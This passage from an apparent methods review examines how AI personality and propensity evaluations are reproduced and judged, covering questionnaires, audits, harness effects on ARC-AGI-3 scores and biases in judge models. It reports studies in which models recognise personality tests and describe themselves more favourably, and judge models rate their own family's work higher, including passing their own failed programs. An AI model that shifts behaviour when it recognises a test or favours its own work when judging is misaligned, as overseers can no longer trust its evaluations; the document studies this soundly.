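The next experiment used 360 questions, each with a short text that contained the answer in half the cases. A model prone to ultracrepidarianism will answer the unanswerable questions, while an overly timid one will decline questions it could have answered. The team prompted the models towards each extreme and towards neutrality, and trained classifiers to predict their success. With ADeLe's 18 demand levels alone, the average AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.69. Adding the ratings for ultracrepidarianism raised it by almost 0.02 in all three conditions. Adding ratings for the other three propensities brought no consistent further gain.

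The team had chosen those questions because ultracrepidarianism should matter for them. A stricter test used six existing benchmarks, including the SAT and a law-school admission test, whose designers had none of these propensities in mind. It covered 12 models and left out the colour preference. When the classifier had already seen other questions from the same benchmarks, the propensity ratings added almost nothing (0.0015). On a benchmark it had never seen, they added 0.019 and improved predictions for 10 of the 12 models.

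That gain is statistically significant (p = 0.0068), but the calculation treats the 12 models as independent, even though they all answered the same questions and came from only four families. The gain is also small compared with the gap between ADeLe's 0.75 on new benchmarks and perfect prediction.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues conclude that propensities measured on one benchmark predict behaviour on other tasks, but their evidence is indirect. The classifiers' extra inputs were ratings of the questions, such as how much caution each one required, and did not include the models' propensity scores from the purpose-built questions. A direct test would check whether a model's unprompted risk-aversion score predicts its choices in a realistic task, such as managing a budget.

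Such a test would need tasks with a correct answer, because the formula defines the band by success and failure. The formula works for a gamble with a best option or a question that can't be answered from the text. It is harder to apply to a model's political leanings or its choice between kindness and frankness, because people disagree about what counts as success. The band also depends on GPT-4.1's estimate of how much of a tendency a model can show on each question and still succeed. If GPT-4.1 consistently placed the bands too far towards caution, every model's estimated risk aversion would shift in the same direction.

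## How reproducible each approach is

A questionnaire looks easy to reproduce: one team publishes the items, and another copies them into prompts and scores the answers the same way. An audit is harder to reproduce because the auditor invents a new test each time, and Slater and colleagues found that the score can depend heavily on the auditor.

A second team repeats the first team's measurement only if it uses the same items, setup and model, and if the items still mean the same thing. A score that barely changes in an exact repeat may change a lot when somebody rewords the prompt or writes new items for the same trait. Exact repeats, changes of setup and new items therefore need separate checks.

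### Exact repeats

Questionnaires give similar scores when nothing changes between runs. *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents* reports 20 runs of the BFI for each of three OpenAI models. GPT-5's standard deviations ranged from 0.16 for conscientiousness to 0.37 for extraversion, compared with 0.66 to 0.90 between people. Even for extraversion, the average of 20 runs has a standard error of about 0.08. Changing the temperature or the amount of reasoning affected the spread of scores but had little effect on the averages.

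At temperature 0 most of this variation disappears, but repeating the test then checks little more than the software. Useless answers can also be repeatable. Five of the 56 models that Meyer and colleagues tested gave the same answer to every item, so their scores would be perfectly repeatable.

### Is it still the same questionnaire?

Researchers often alter a standard questionnaire before giving it to a model. *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable* (Shu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) turned 693 questions from 39 questionnaires into yes/no questions and reworded those that contained a negation. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2026) adapted the BFI for language models, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects".

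Even sensible rewording can change what an item measures. A model could easily focus on negative aspects when reviewing a contract without seeming depressed, so neuroticism scores in two papers may be based on different questions. Leaving items out can matter just as much, because it can change the balance of forward- and reverse-keyed items, which can make the same model look anxious or calm.

### Small changes to the setup

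Shu and colleagues gave their questions to 17 models at temperature 0 and changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the answers. Adding a single space after the final colon of the prompt cut Falcon-7B's valid answers from 100% to 0%. GPT-4 kept answering, but 7% of its answers differed between a prompt that ended with a line break and one that ended with a space. The larger Flan-T5 models gave the same answers in both cases.

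The team also reversed the meaning of each statement, which should have reversed the answer. Ten of the 15 models in this test reversed their answers about half the time or less, no better than guessing. These models are old, and apart from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 none had more than 13 billion parameters, so the exact figures are weak evidence about current systems. The Flan-T5 results do show that sensitivity to spacing depends on the model and is not inherent in the method.

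Tosato and colleagues ran a much larger test, called PERSIST, with 25 open models and more than two million answers. The models took the BFI and a 27-item questionnaire about narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. They answered one question at a time, with their earlier answers in view. The team shuffled the questions into 250 orders and, in another experiment, reworded each question in 100 ways.

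Larger models were steadier, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. The other results were mixed:

| Change | Effect on the variation in answers |
|---|---|
| Rewording the questions as well as shuffling them | Rose in the four models above 50 billion parameters; no clear change in the 19 smaller ones |
| Showing the model its earlier answers | Fell in the four larger models; rose in the 19 smaller ones |
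| Having the model reason before it answers | Rose in most cases |
| Using items adapted for language models | No clear change |

Tosato and colleagues' conclusion that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behaviour is stronger than their data support. The standard deviation of 0.3 is for answers to single questions, and a model that answers 4 in nine orders out of ten and 3 in the tenth would have the same figure. Each BFI trait score averages about nine items, so its standard deviation would be only 0.1 if the items varied independently, but would stay at 0.3 if the order shifted all nine answers in the same direction. We can't tell from the question-level figures which is the case.

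The effect of question order also depends on whether the tester asks the items in one conversation. If each item goes into a fresh conversation, as in the studies by Serapio-García and colleagues and by Meyer and colleagues, the model never sees the other items, so their order cannot matter. Two teams can thus give the same 44 items to the same model and disagree about whether order affects the results because only one of them asked the items in a single conversation.

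### A change of language

Researchers at a Chinese university gave the BFI-2 to five chatbots, 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, in a study published in *Royal Society Open Science* in 2026. *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, an article on the Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, lists the chatbots as ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Le Chat. Answers were steady within a language, but ChatGPT-4o's openness averaged 4.74 in English and 4.03 in Chinese. The gap of 0.71 is slightly larger than the standard deviation of openness between people in the sample mentioned earlier. A team that tested only in English could reproduce its result many times without discovering the difference between languages.

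This finding is compatible with the standard deviations of just 0.3 or 0.4 that Huang and colleagues reported after varying the language and four other features of the setup. If half of a model's results were all 4.74 and the other half were all 4.03, their standard deviation would be 0.36. The overall spread can therefore be modest even when two settings give very different results, and most users only ever use one setting.

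Scores on other scales also change with the language, and not always in the same direction. In *AIPsychoBench* (2025), scores on the emotional part of a perfectionism scale were 9.1% higher in Japanese than in English and 9.0% higher in Chinese. Two scores on a questionnaire about thinking styles were about 6% lower in French than in English. The effect also appears when a realistic situation replaces the questionnaire. In *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, ChatGPT-4o assessed a friend who might be depressed. Its average rating for how likely it was to recommend a therapist was 81.20 in English and 72.27 in Chinese.

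It is hard to tell what has changed in such cases. The translated item may have a slightly different meaning, the model may describe itself differently in Chinese without acting differently, or it may really act differently. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026) reports research in which Claude used more polite phrasing and showed greater warmth in Arabic. If a model is warmer in one language than in another, a good test of warmth should score it differently in each, and averaging the scores would hide a difference that a developer needs to know about.

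### Recording how the test was given

*R.U.Psycho?* (Schelb, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) describes much of the early research in this area as haphazard and impossible to reproduce outside the exact settings of each study, which the published papers often document badly. Their software, R.U.Psycho, puts an entire experiment into one configuration file that lists the models, the prompt template, any personas and the questionnaire with its answer options. Another team can load the file and run the same experiment, or change one line and see how the results change.

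The software also standardises how it turns a model's reply into a number. A chatbot may write "My answer is neither Option 1 nor 4" before it gives its choice. Schelb and colleagues compared a simple rule, which picks the answer option that shares the most words and numbers with the reply, with a small model they had trained to do the same job. The rule did better on 484 replies that they had labelled by hand. It could not match 1.99% of replies to any option when the prompt gave instructions like those for a human participant, compared with 1.17% when the prompt asked for a structured data format.

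Teams treat unusable replies differently. Miotto and colleagues dropped the individual replies, whereas Tosato and colleagues discarded any run that contained an invalid answer. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of being invalid, discarding whole runs would remove 36% of runs on the 44-item BFI. The remaining runs might not be typical, because a model that refuses to say whether it is depressed would drop out of the results more often.

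A configuration file makes an experiment repeatable, but it can't show that the settings were good. In their own experiments, Schelb and colleagues used compressed models to fit limited memory, a temperature of 1.0, and personas with names common among groups such as Hispanic or white Americans. Another team running the full-size models might get different scores, but the two teams could compare their files to see which settings differ. They couldn't do that if a paper reported only that the researchers "gave GPT-4 the BFI".

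### Models that change or disappear

Developers update proprietary models and eventually withdraw them. An outsider may not know whether a model's name still refers to the same system, and once the model is withdrawn, even a complete record of the setup isn't enough to repeat an evaluation. Scimex's *Do chatbots have distinct, reliable personalities?*, a summary of research from the University of Novi Sad, reports that Llama 3 and GPT-4o were fairly consistent over time, while GPT-4 and Gemini were less so.

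Open-weight models stay available because anyone can keep a copy, so the PERSIST results on them should remain checkable for longer than the figures for ChatGPT-4o in two languages.

Audits are more exposed to this problem than questionnaires because a questionnaire needs only the target model to stay available, while an audit also needs the auditor and the judge. If the judge is no longer available, researchers can apply a new one to the saved transcripts and see how much the scores change. They can't replace the auditor this way, because its later messages responded to the original target's answers and may make no sense if a new target gives different answers.

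### Ability tests have the same problem

Changes in setup also affect tests with clear right or wrong answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle environments in which a system has to discover the rules and goal by exploring. The *harness* is the software that connects the model to the test. The standard harness lets a model choose notes to carry forward as it plays, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

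OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported an ARC-AGI-3 score of 99.9% in its launch text, *GPT-6 Astra*. The model achieved this with OpenAI's own harness and scored 62.7% with the standard one (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, but only with an adapter from OpenAI (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*). It scored 70.3% with the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026).

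| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Changing the setup changed the result by about 30 points or more, while moving to the newer model changed it by at most 7.6 points. Someone comparing the older model's 99.9% with the newer model's 70.3% would conclude that OpenAI's models had got much worse.

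Both columns are valid. The standard setup suits comparisons between developers because every model gets the same help. The adapted setup better reflects what a customer could get from the model with software built around it. The higher score belongs to the model and the harness together, since a harness can't solve anything without a model, though Constantin's title credits the harness.

Repeating such a result can also be expensive. The standard run of GPT-6 Astra cost $26,000, and few university groups would spend that much to check a published number. A 44-item questionnaire costs very little to repeat, which is an advantage of short fixed scales even when their scores are hard to interpret.

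### Why a stable score can be far from the true average

Drawing new items is the hardest test of reproducibility, and repeating the old items doesn't help predict the result. In this invented example, a team wants to know a model's average sycophancy across all the scenarios that the definition of sycophancy covers. The variance in scores is 4 between scenarios and 1 between repeated runs of the same scenario. The team can do 200 runs.

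If the team spreads $n$ runs evenly over $S$ randomly chosen scenarios, the standard error of the average is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{4}{S} + \frac{1}{n}}$$

If it later repeats the same scenarios, the differences between them stay as they were, and only the variation between runs remains:

$$SE_{\text{repeat}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{200}} \approx 0.07$$

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Standard error | Variation between repeats of the same set |
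|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

All three sets look equally good when rerun. But if a second team wrote its own ten scenarios, the difference between its result and the first team's would have a standard deviation of 0.9. Because each team could reproduce its own score almost exactly, each might suspect the other of a mistake.

A questionnaire has the same limit as the frozen set. Its items are a small selection of the possible statements about a trait, and repeating them cannot show whether a different selection would give the same score. The agreement between GPT-5's 20 runs on the BFI is evidence only about those 44 items. The small error is the right one to report if a researcher cares only about those items, but most people who read that a model is "conscientious" will assume the claim is broader.

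For flexible frameworks, disagreement between two generated test suites seems less serious in light of the example, because part of it is uncertainty that would have been hidden with a fixed test set. Increasing the number of scenarios from ten to a hundred also cuts the error by two-thirds without increasing the total number of runs. Running each scenario 20 times is wasteful unless the researchers want to know about that particular scenario.

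The setup, meaning the prompt wording and similar choices, is another source of error. Suppose it shifts all the scores up or down, with a variance of 0.25 between setups. If the team runs its hundred scenarios in one setup, the standard error rises from 0.21 to 0.54, and more runs in that setup can't bring it below 0.5. If the team divides the same 200 runs over five setups, the standard error is 0.31. Fixing one official prompt would make the score easier to repeat, but the score would describe the model's behaviour only under that prompt.

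Testing two models on the same scenarios, like using shared seeds in audits, removes much of the variation between scenarios from the comparison. Some variation remains when a scenario changes one model's behavior but not the other's, so a ranking based on ten shared scenarios may still change with another ten.

### Freezing items and renewing them

When researchers fix a set of items so that others can repeat the test, contamination becomes more likely as the items spread. In a test of ability, contamination raises the score because the model can recall answers it could not have worked out. A personality questionnaire has no correct answers to recall, but a model that has memorised it could give the typical or flattering answer every time. Such memorisation makes scores more repeatable but less informative, so a rise in consistency from one generation of models to the next isn't necessarily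 an improvement.

A model can also recognise a questionnaire or an audit without having seen the exact items. Rewording the items deals with exact memorisation but does little to prevent this recognition.

Another option is to keep the items secret, and ARC Prize reports GPT-6 Astra's standard score on a set it calls semi-private. But outsiders can't rerun items they can't see, so they have to trust the organisation that holds them. The company that runs the model may still see the items as they pass through its servers.

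The alternative is to write new items regularly, but this makes old and new scores hard to compare. A lower average may mean that the new model is less sycophantic or that the new scenarios are less likely to provoke sycophancy. Exam boards address this problem by reusing some questions, called *anchor items*, which show how much of a change in scores comes from the people taking the exam. In another invented example, model A is tested on the old scenarios, model B on the new ones, and both on the same 20 anchor scenarios.

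| | Anchor scenarios | Other old scenarios | New scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 3.0 | 3.1 | not tested |
| Model B | 3.4 | not tested | 2.9 |

Model B is probably more sycophantic than model A, although it scored 2.9 on the new scenarios and model A scored 3.1 on the old ones. On the anchors, model B scored 0.4 higher. The old scenarios produced scores 0.1 above the anchors and the new ones produced scores 0.5 below them, so the new scenarios are milder by about 0.6. On the old scenarios, model B would probably have scored about 2.9 + 0.6 = 3.5.

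This works only if the anchors measure both models equally well. If model B had seen the anchors in training and learned to resist the irritated user in each one, its anchor score would be too low and the correction would be wrong, so it makes sense to keep anchors private and replace a few at a time. Twenty anchors is also a small number when scenarios differ a lot in how they affect different models.

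Researchers can also run the same stored copy of an open-weight model on the complete old and new sets to find out how much the sets differ for that model. This is impractical with people, because a person who sits last year's exam learns something from it before sitting this year's, while the stored copy starts fresh in every conversation. With several models, researchers could see whether the difference is the same for all of them.

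In adaptive audits, a repeated seed instruction is a weaker anchor than a repeated question because the auditor may turn it into a different conversation. Before replacing an auditor, a team can run the old and new ones on the same seeds and targets. ADeLe needs anchors only when the rater changes. A new rater model should first rate a few hundred questions that the old one has rated, so that researchers can check whether the levels shift.

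### What each case has to publish

In all six cases, researchers need to report the exact version of the target model, the date, the language, the full prompts, the sampling settings, and how they handled unusable replies. The table lists what else another team would need in each case and what is most likely to prevent an exact rerun.

| Case | What else to publish | Main obstacle to a rerun |
|---|---|---|
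| Standard personality questionnaire | Every item as the model saw it, all personas and wordings, and whether the score comes from replies or token probabilities | Changes to the model, or its withdrawal |
| Forward- and reverse-keyed items in 56 models | The keying of each item, the order of the answer options, the list of models, and any models left out of an analysis | Collecting the same 56 models again |
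| Questionnaire answers set beside behaviour | The questionnaire, the full task, the order of the two, and whether they shared a conversation | Small changes in the conversation that prime the model |
| Questionnaire items rewritten as situational judgement tests | All scenarios and replies, the scoring key, the human ratings behind it, and the judge model where there is one | Access to token probabilities, or to the same judge |
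| Audits by an auditor model | Seeds, auditor and judge versions, their instructions, tools and reference material, the number of turns, and complete transcripts | The auditor writes a different conversation each time |
| Rubrics for demand levels | The rubrics, the rater model, the rating of every question, the target's answers, and the rule for fitting the ability curve | A new rater may apply the rubrics differently |

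## Where subjective judgement enters

Defining the trait, writing the items or rubric, answering the questions and scoring the answers all involve judgement, so two teams can get exactly the same score because they share the same opinions. With a questionnaire, people make most of these judgements before the model receives the first item, whereas in an audit many come afterwards, when a judge model reads the transcript.

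### Defining the trait and writing the test

Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LMLPA*, object that BFI items such as "I see myself as someone who can be moody" assume emotions that language models cannot have. They instead define a model's personality as a pattern in its language. They rewrote the BFI as open-ended questions, had psychology experts check them, and used another model to score the written answers. This avoids the effect of option order, which was serious on the original BFI. When the team reversed the options, the two sets of answers agreed at only 0.401, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the new version needs a rater, and it changes what "neuroticism" means. A model could count as neurotic under only one of the two definitions, and no experiment can settle which one a researcher should use.

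Flexible frameworks also depend on definitions. *Fig* (Gu, Wang and Ouporov, 2026) describes software that adapts or invents games to draw out behaviours such as deception and betrayal. The paper defines deception as keeping up a false belief over several turns, so a single lie might not count. Successful cooperation requires a "mutually beneficial outcome", and the judge model sometimes equated this with winning the game. In Avalon, a game with hidden roles, the judge counted 15 completed acts of cooperation but only two successes, mostly because another player later assassinated the one who had cooperated. Many people would call those acts successful. A model generates the rubrics, so the researchers did not make all of these choices themselves.

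### Answers that change when the test is recognisable

Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave eight models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire. They put between one and 20 questions in each prompt and started a new conversation every time. *PNAS Nexus* later published the study. With more questions in view, GPT-4 described itself more favourably on every trait:

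| Trait | One question per prompt | 20 questions per prompt | Change, in human standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 | +1.40 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 | +1.42 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 | +0.89 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 | +1.20 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 | −1.11 |

All eight models shifted in this direction. When the number of questions per prompt rose from one to ten, the average change ranged from 0.18 standard deviations for Llama 2 to 1.06 for GPT-4. The models probably recognised the test. Given five of the questions, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 identified them as part of a personality survey more than 90% of the time. Telling GPT-4 that it was taking such a survey had about the same effect as asking five questions at once.

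A growing tendency to agree cannot explain the whole shift, because it would, for example, have lowered GPT-4's agreeableness score when every item was reverse-keyed. GPT-4 still described itself more favourably on that version, by 0.54 standard deviations on average, compared with 1.15 when every item was forward-keyed.

These models are now old, but later ones show a similar effect. O'Malley (2026), in *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models*, gave four OpenAI models from 2024 questionnaires about anxiety, depression, drinking and lifestyle. The models answered as a random member of the public, seeing either one item at a time or the whole questionnaire. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, the answers were healthier when the model could see the whole questionnaire. Both exceptions concerned drinking, which GPT-4o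 mini reported more of when it saw the whole questionnaire.

O'Malley's experiment shows that presentation affects the scores, but it does not establish whether single items or the whole questionnaire gives the truer score. On the anxiety questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 21, the four models averaged between 13.0 and 15.8 with single items and between 7.6 and 10.1 with the whole questionnaire. The average in a large German sample was about 3, so the supposedly biased answers to the whole questionnaire were closer to those of the general public. O'Malley also acknowledges that a longer prompt may change answers for reasons unrelated to making a good impression.

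The same doubt applies to newer models' favourable self-descriptions. In *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with 3.55 and 3.04 in people. This could be flattery, or GPT-5 could really be more careful and even-tempered than most people when it answers users. A researcher has to look at its behaviour to find out which is true.

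### Making flattery harder

A questionnaire can limit self-flattery by making the respondent choose between equally attractive statements. For example, a respondent who wants to impress can agree with both "I am kind" and "I am well organised", but can pick only one when asked which is more accurate.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built 30 such pairs and tested nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families. Each model played 50 characters with known personalities, under instructions either to answer honestly or to make the best possible impression. When the models rated the 60 statements separately, scores shifted significantly towards the flattering end for all 45 combinations of model and trait, compared with only four when the statements were paired.

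Part of this improvement may come from noisier scores. The paired version collects 30 answers instead of 60, and the team divided each average shift by its variation between characters, so extra noise makes the shift look smaller. The paired scores also matched the characters' intended personalities less well, although most correlations stayed above 0.50. Because the models had instructions to fake, the experiment does not show how much they flatter themselves without being told to.

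The pairs also depend on a judgement about which statements are equally attractive. That judgement came from ratings by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were both among the models tested. Okada and colleagues checked the ratings against human norms, but caution that what counts as desirable varies between cultures.

### What users and readers see

Researchers can ask outside observers to rate a chatbot's personality instead of relying on its self-report. In *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024) made 500 chatbots from GPT-4o, telling each to be extremely high or low on one Big Five trait. The chatbots did five kinds of task, such as planning a trip or giving emotional support. Each of 500 people worked with one chatbot and then rated its personality.

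The chatbots' self-reports on three personality questionnaires agreed closely, with correlations averaging about 0.85. But the correlation between self-reports and users' ratings was 0.58 for agreeableness and only 0.20 to 0.33 for the other traits. In emotional support, the correlation for conscientiousness was −0.03.

Because only one person rated each chatbot, some of this disagreement is noise. If two measures have reliabilities $R_1$ and $R_2$, random error reduces a true correlation $r$ to

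$$r_{\text{observed}} = r\sqrt{R_1R_2}$$

Zou and colleagues could not estimate the reliability of a single user's rating. If it were 0.3, and the reliability of the self-reports were 0.85, an observed correlation of 0.23 would correspond to a true correlation of about 0.46, so the mismatch between self-reports and user ratings would be smaller than it looks but still large.

The users' ratings may also have been accurate. In the tutoring task, users rated chatbots told to be extremely conscientious 4.20 for conscientiousness on average, and those told to be the opposite 4.17. If the instruction hardly changed how a chatbot taught, a self-report that repeated the instruction would differ from what users saw.

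Users' ratings have their own bias, because people who enjoy a conversation may rate everything about the chatbot favourably. In travel planning, perceived conscientiousness correlated at 0.76 with users' ratings of the experience, while no self-reported trait correlated above 0.17 with those ratings on any task. Part of this difference probably arises because the same users rated both the chatbot's personality and the experience.

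Human and machine raters can also disagree about the same text. Sophie Körner and colleagues in Mainz collected 70 written self-descriptions from people and 70 from seven language models, all in German. The models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* summarises the results, which *Scientific Reports* published in November 2026.

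Ten people and six chatbots then judged the authors' personalities from the texts. The chatbots rated the human authors as more open and higher in self-esteem than the human raters did. The human raters gave the models higher scores than they gave the human authors on every trait, especially emotional stability. But they had read only self-descriptions, so flattering texts could have raised the scores. They also recognised whether a person or a model had written a text 83% of the time, so their expectations about AI may have influenced the ratings.

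### What judge models favour

Judge models tend to prefer answers from their own model family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four families of open-weight models answer 194 prompts. A judge from each family then compared every pair of answers in both orders. The table shows how often each family's answers won, counting a split decision as half a win.

| Family that wrote the answer | Wins with its own family's judge | Average wins with the other three judges | Difference |
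|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points |

Comparing a judge's scores for its own family's answers with its scores for other families' answers mixes bias with differences in quality. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62% and the other families' answers an average of 46%, but about half of that 16-point gap reflects quality, since the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly. The same calculation would make the Yi judge look unbiased, because the lower quality of Yi's answers offsets the judge's bias toward them.

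Familiarity may explain much of the judges' preference for answers from their own model family. On average, judges assigned each token in those answers about twice the probability they assigned to tokens in other answers. Adjusting for this reduced the preference by 61% on the scale that Awuni and colleagues used, although more predictable text may also be better.

Order mattered even more for these judges. In 55.4% of pairs, swapping the answers changed the winner. Random mistakes alone cannot produce such a high figure. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability $p$ each time, the two verdicts differ with probability

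$$2p(1-p) \le 0.5$$

Suppose a judge ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability $q$. If it sees a pair in both orders, it names different winners with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Gemma changed its verdict in 78.8% of pairs, which would correspond to a $q$ of about 0.88. This position bias affects comparisons of two texts, such as the realism tests for audits, but not a judge that scores one transcript at a time.

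Judges also differ in how they treat length. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compared four judge models and found a length bias in all but Skywork. Such a difference may not show up in an overall measure of agreement with people, so researchers have to test for it directly.

Even yes-or-no questions with checkable answers leave room for bias. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked language models to judge whether computer programs passed particular tests, then compared the verdicts with the real results. GPT-5 was 20 times more likely to say that a failed program had passed if GPT-5 had written the program than if an unrelated model had. This is partly because GPT-5's mistakes are hard to spot, but the ratio was still about 14 on the hardest programs. Overall, though, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts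 were right. On a second benchmark, which tested instruction following, only two of 12 judges clearly favoured their own work.

### Strict and lenient judges

A judge that is equally strict with every system leaves the ranking unchanged, but two judges can also disagree about which system is worse.

*Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) describes software that generates test conversations from the specifications of seven sets of tools, including Slack and Git. A Gemini model and then a Qwen model scored the conversations. Their average scores for correct use of tools were almost identical, but their averages for coherence differed by about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemini rated Git's conversations the least coherent, while Qwen rated Adobe Illustrator's lowest. A uniform difference in strictness could not have changed the order, so the judges must also have disagreed about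 particular conversations.

In this invented example, three judges score the same three chatbots from 1 to 10:

| | Chatbot X | Chatbot Y | Chatbot Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 8 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Judge B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Judge C | 5 | 6 | 1 | 4 |

Subtracting each judge's average gives judges A and B identical results of +2, 0 and −2. Judge C's results become +1, +2 and −3, so C still prefers Y. The correction removes differences in overall strictness but not a judge's opinion of a particular chatbot.

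Pombal and colleagues made this kind of correction to scores on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. After allowing for each model's general strictness, GPT-5 still scored itself about 4 points out of 100 higher than a panel of five other judges did, and Gemma 3 4B scored itself almost 11 points higher. These figures measure disagreement with the panel, because nobody had established the correct scores.

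### Why agreement is not accuracy

Researchers usually defend a judge model by showing that it agrees with people. Gu and colleagues had reviewers decide whether a player in a newly generated game had attempted the behaviour under study. The judge matched the reviewers' labels in 48 of 54 cases (89%), while pairs of reviewers agreed in 23 of 29 (79%). On games adapted from existing collections, the figures were 86% and 85% respectively.

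A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with one another if the people make unrelated mistakes. Suppose each reviewer is right 88% of the time. Two reviewers then agree in

$$0.88^2 + 0.12^2 \approx 0.79$$

of cases, while a perfect judge agrees with each reviewer in 88%. These numbers are almost the same as the real ones, so the results are compatible with a very accurate judge. But the samples are small enough for the ten-point difference to be chance. The 54 comparisons also seem to come from two reviewers labelling the same 30 episodes, in which case they are not independent.

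The results are equally consistent with a shared mistake. If the reviewers and the judge all counted legitimate bluffing as deception, they would still agree closely, but all those labels would be wrong. This is a realistic concern for Fig, because its reviewers often said that normal play was hard to distinguish from the behaviour the game was supposed to test.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often judge models share mistakes. Nine models from seven companies decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 pairs of sentences with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391. The formula used earlier for groups of similar audits then gives the effective number of independent judges:

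$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} \approx 2.2$$

All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. The majority verdict was right in 72.0% of cases, and the best single judge in 71.8%.

Kohli's standard was a majority opinion, and some of the sentences are ambiguous. But even on pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the judges had the equivalent of only 2.7 independent votes. The task also differs from scoring a long conversation, so the exact number may not apply to audits.

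### What each remedy can fix

| Remedy | What it can fix | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower judging task | Vague overall impressions | Bias in deciding what each answer indicates |
| A rubric with examples for each level | Different readings of the scale | A poor definition; preference for one's own family |
| Judging pairs in both orders | Preference for the first or second answer | Preference for a family or for length |
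| Judges from several families | One family's preference for its own answers | Mistakes that the families share |
| Statistical correction for severity | General strictness or leniency | Strictness towards particular systems |
| A sample labelled by people | The judge's average error | Errors that the people also make |

STAR's judge has one of the narrowest tasks, since it only has to match a reply to one of two actions. Fig replaces some judgement with automatic checks of the game's state, such as whether a player received a reward. If a check detects the behaviour, it overrides the judge; otherwise the judge's verdict stands, because many kinds of deception leave no trace that software can check.

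Detailed rubrics help most when the levels have a clear order, as in ADeLe's scales of difficulty. More detail is not always better. Gu and colleagues' game-specific rubrics took more resources to produce than their general rubric, but matched human labels in 45 of 54 cases, compared with 48 for the general one. The topic of a criterion also matters. Pombal and colleagues found that judges favoured themselves more on criteria about communication or emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy.

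A panel of judges from several model families is a good defence against family preference. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five families reduced self-preference without reducing accuracy, though some bias remained. Such a panel is less effective against ordinary mistakes. In Kohli's study, judges from the same company shared only slightly more errors than judges from different companies, and the most similar pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Going from five judges to nine raised the effective number of independent judges only from 1.96 to 2.18.

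Correcting for differences in judges' severity requires some material that all the judges have scored, just as comparing old and new tests requires anchor items. Even then, the correction cannot be used to tell whether all the judges are too lenient.

Labels from people can address this. If a judge catches a share $s$ of real cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, a measured rate $m$ corresponds to a true rate of

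$$t = \frac{m - f}{s - f}$$

In the earlier audit example, where $s$ was 90%, $f$ was 2% and the measured rate was 2.88%, the formula gives the true rate of 1%. But the researchers have to estimate $f$ from labelled transcripts. If the judge wrongly flags eight of 400 harmless transcripts, the real value of $f$ could be anywhere from 1% to 3.9%, and the true rate from zero to about 2%.

Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt that when a judge model is no more capable than the model it judges, no correction method can cut the number of labels needed by more than half.

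The quality of the labels also depends on who provides them. Awuni and colleagues recruited three researchers to compare 400 pairs of answers and excluded one of them for careless work. The other two agreed on 66.5% of the pairs. For a question such as whether a reply is too deferential, more labels may show how people disagree without establishing a correct answer, so the score depends on whose opinions the team chose to collect.
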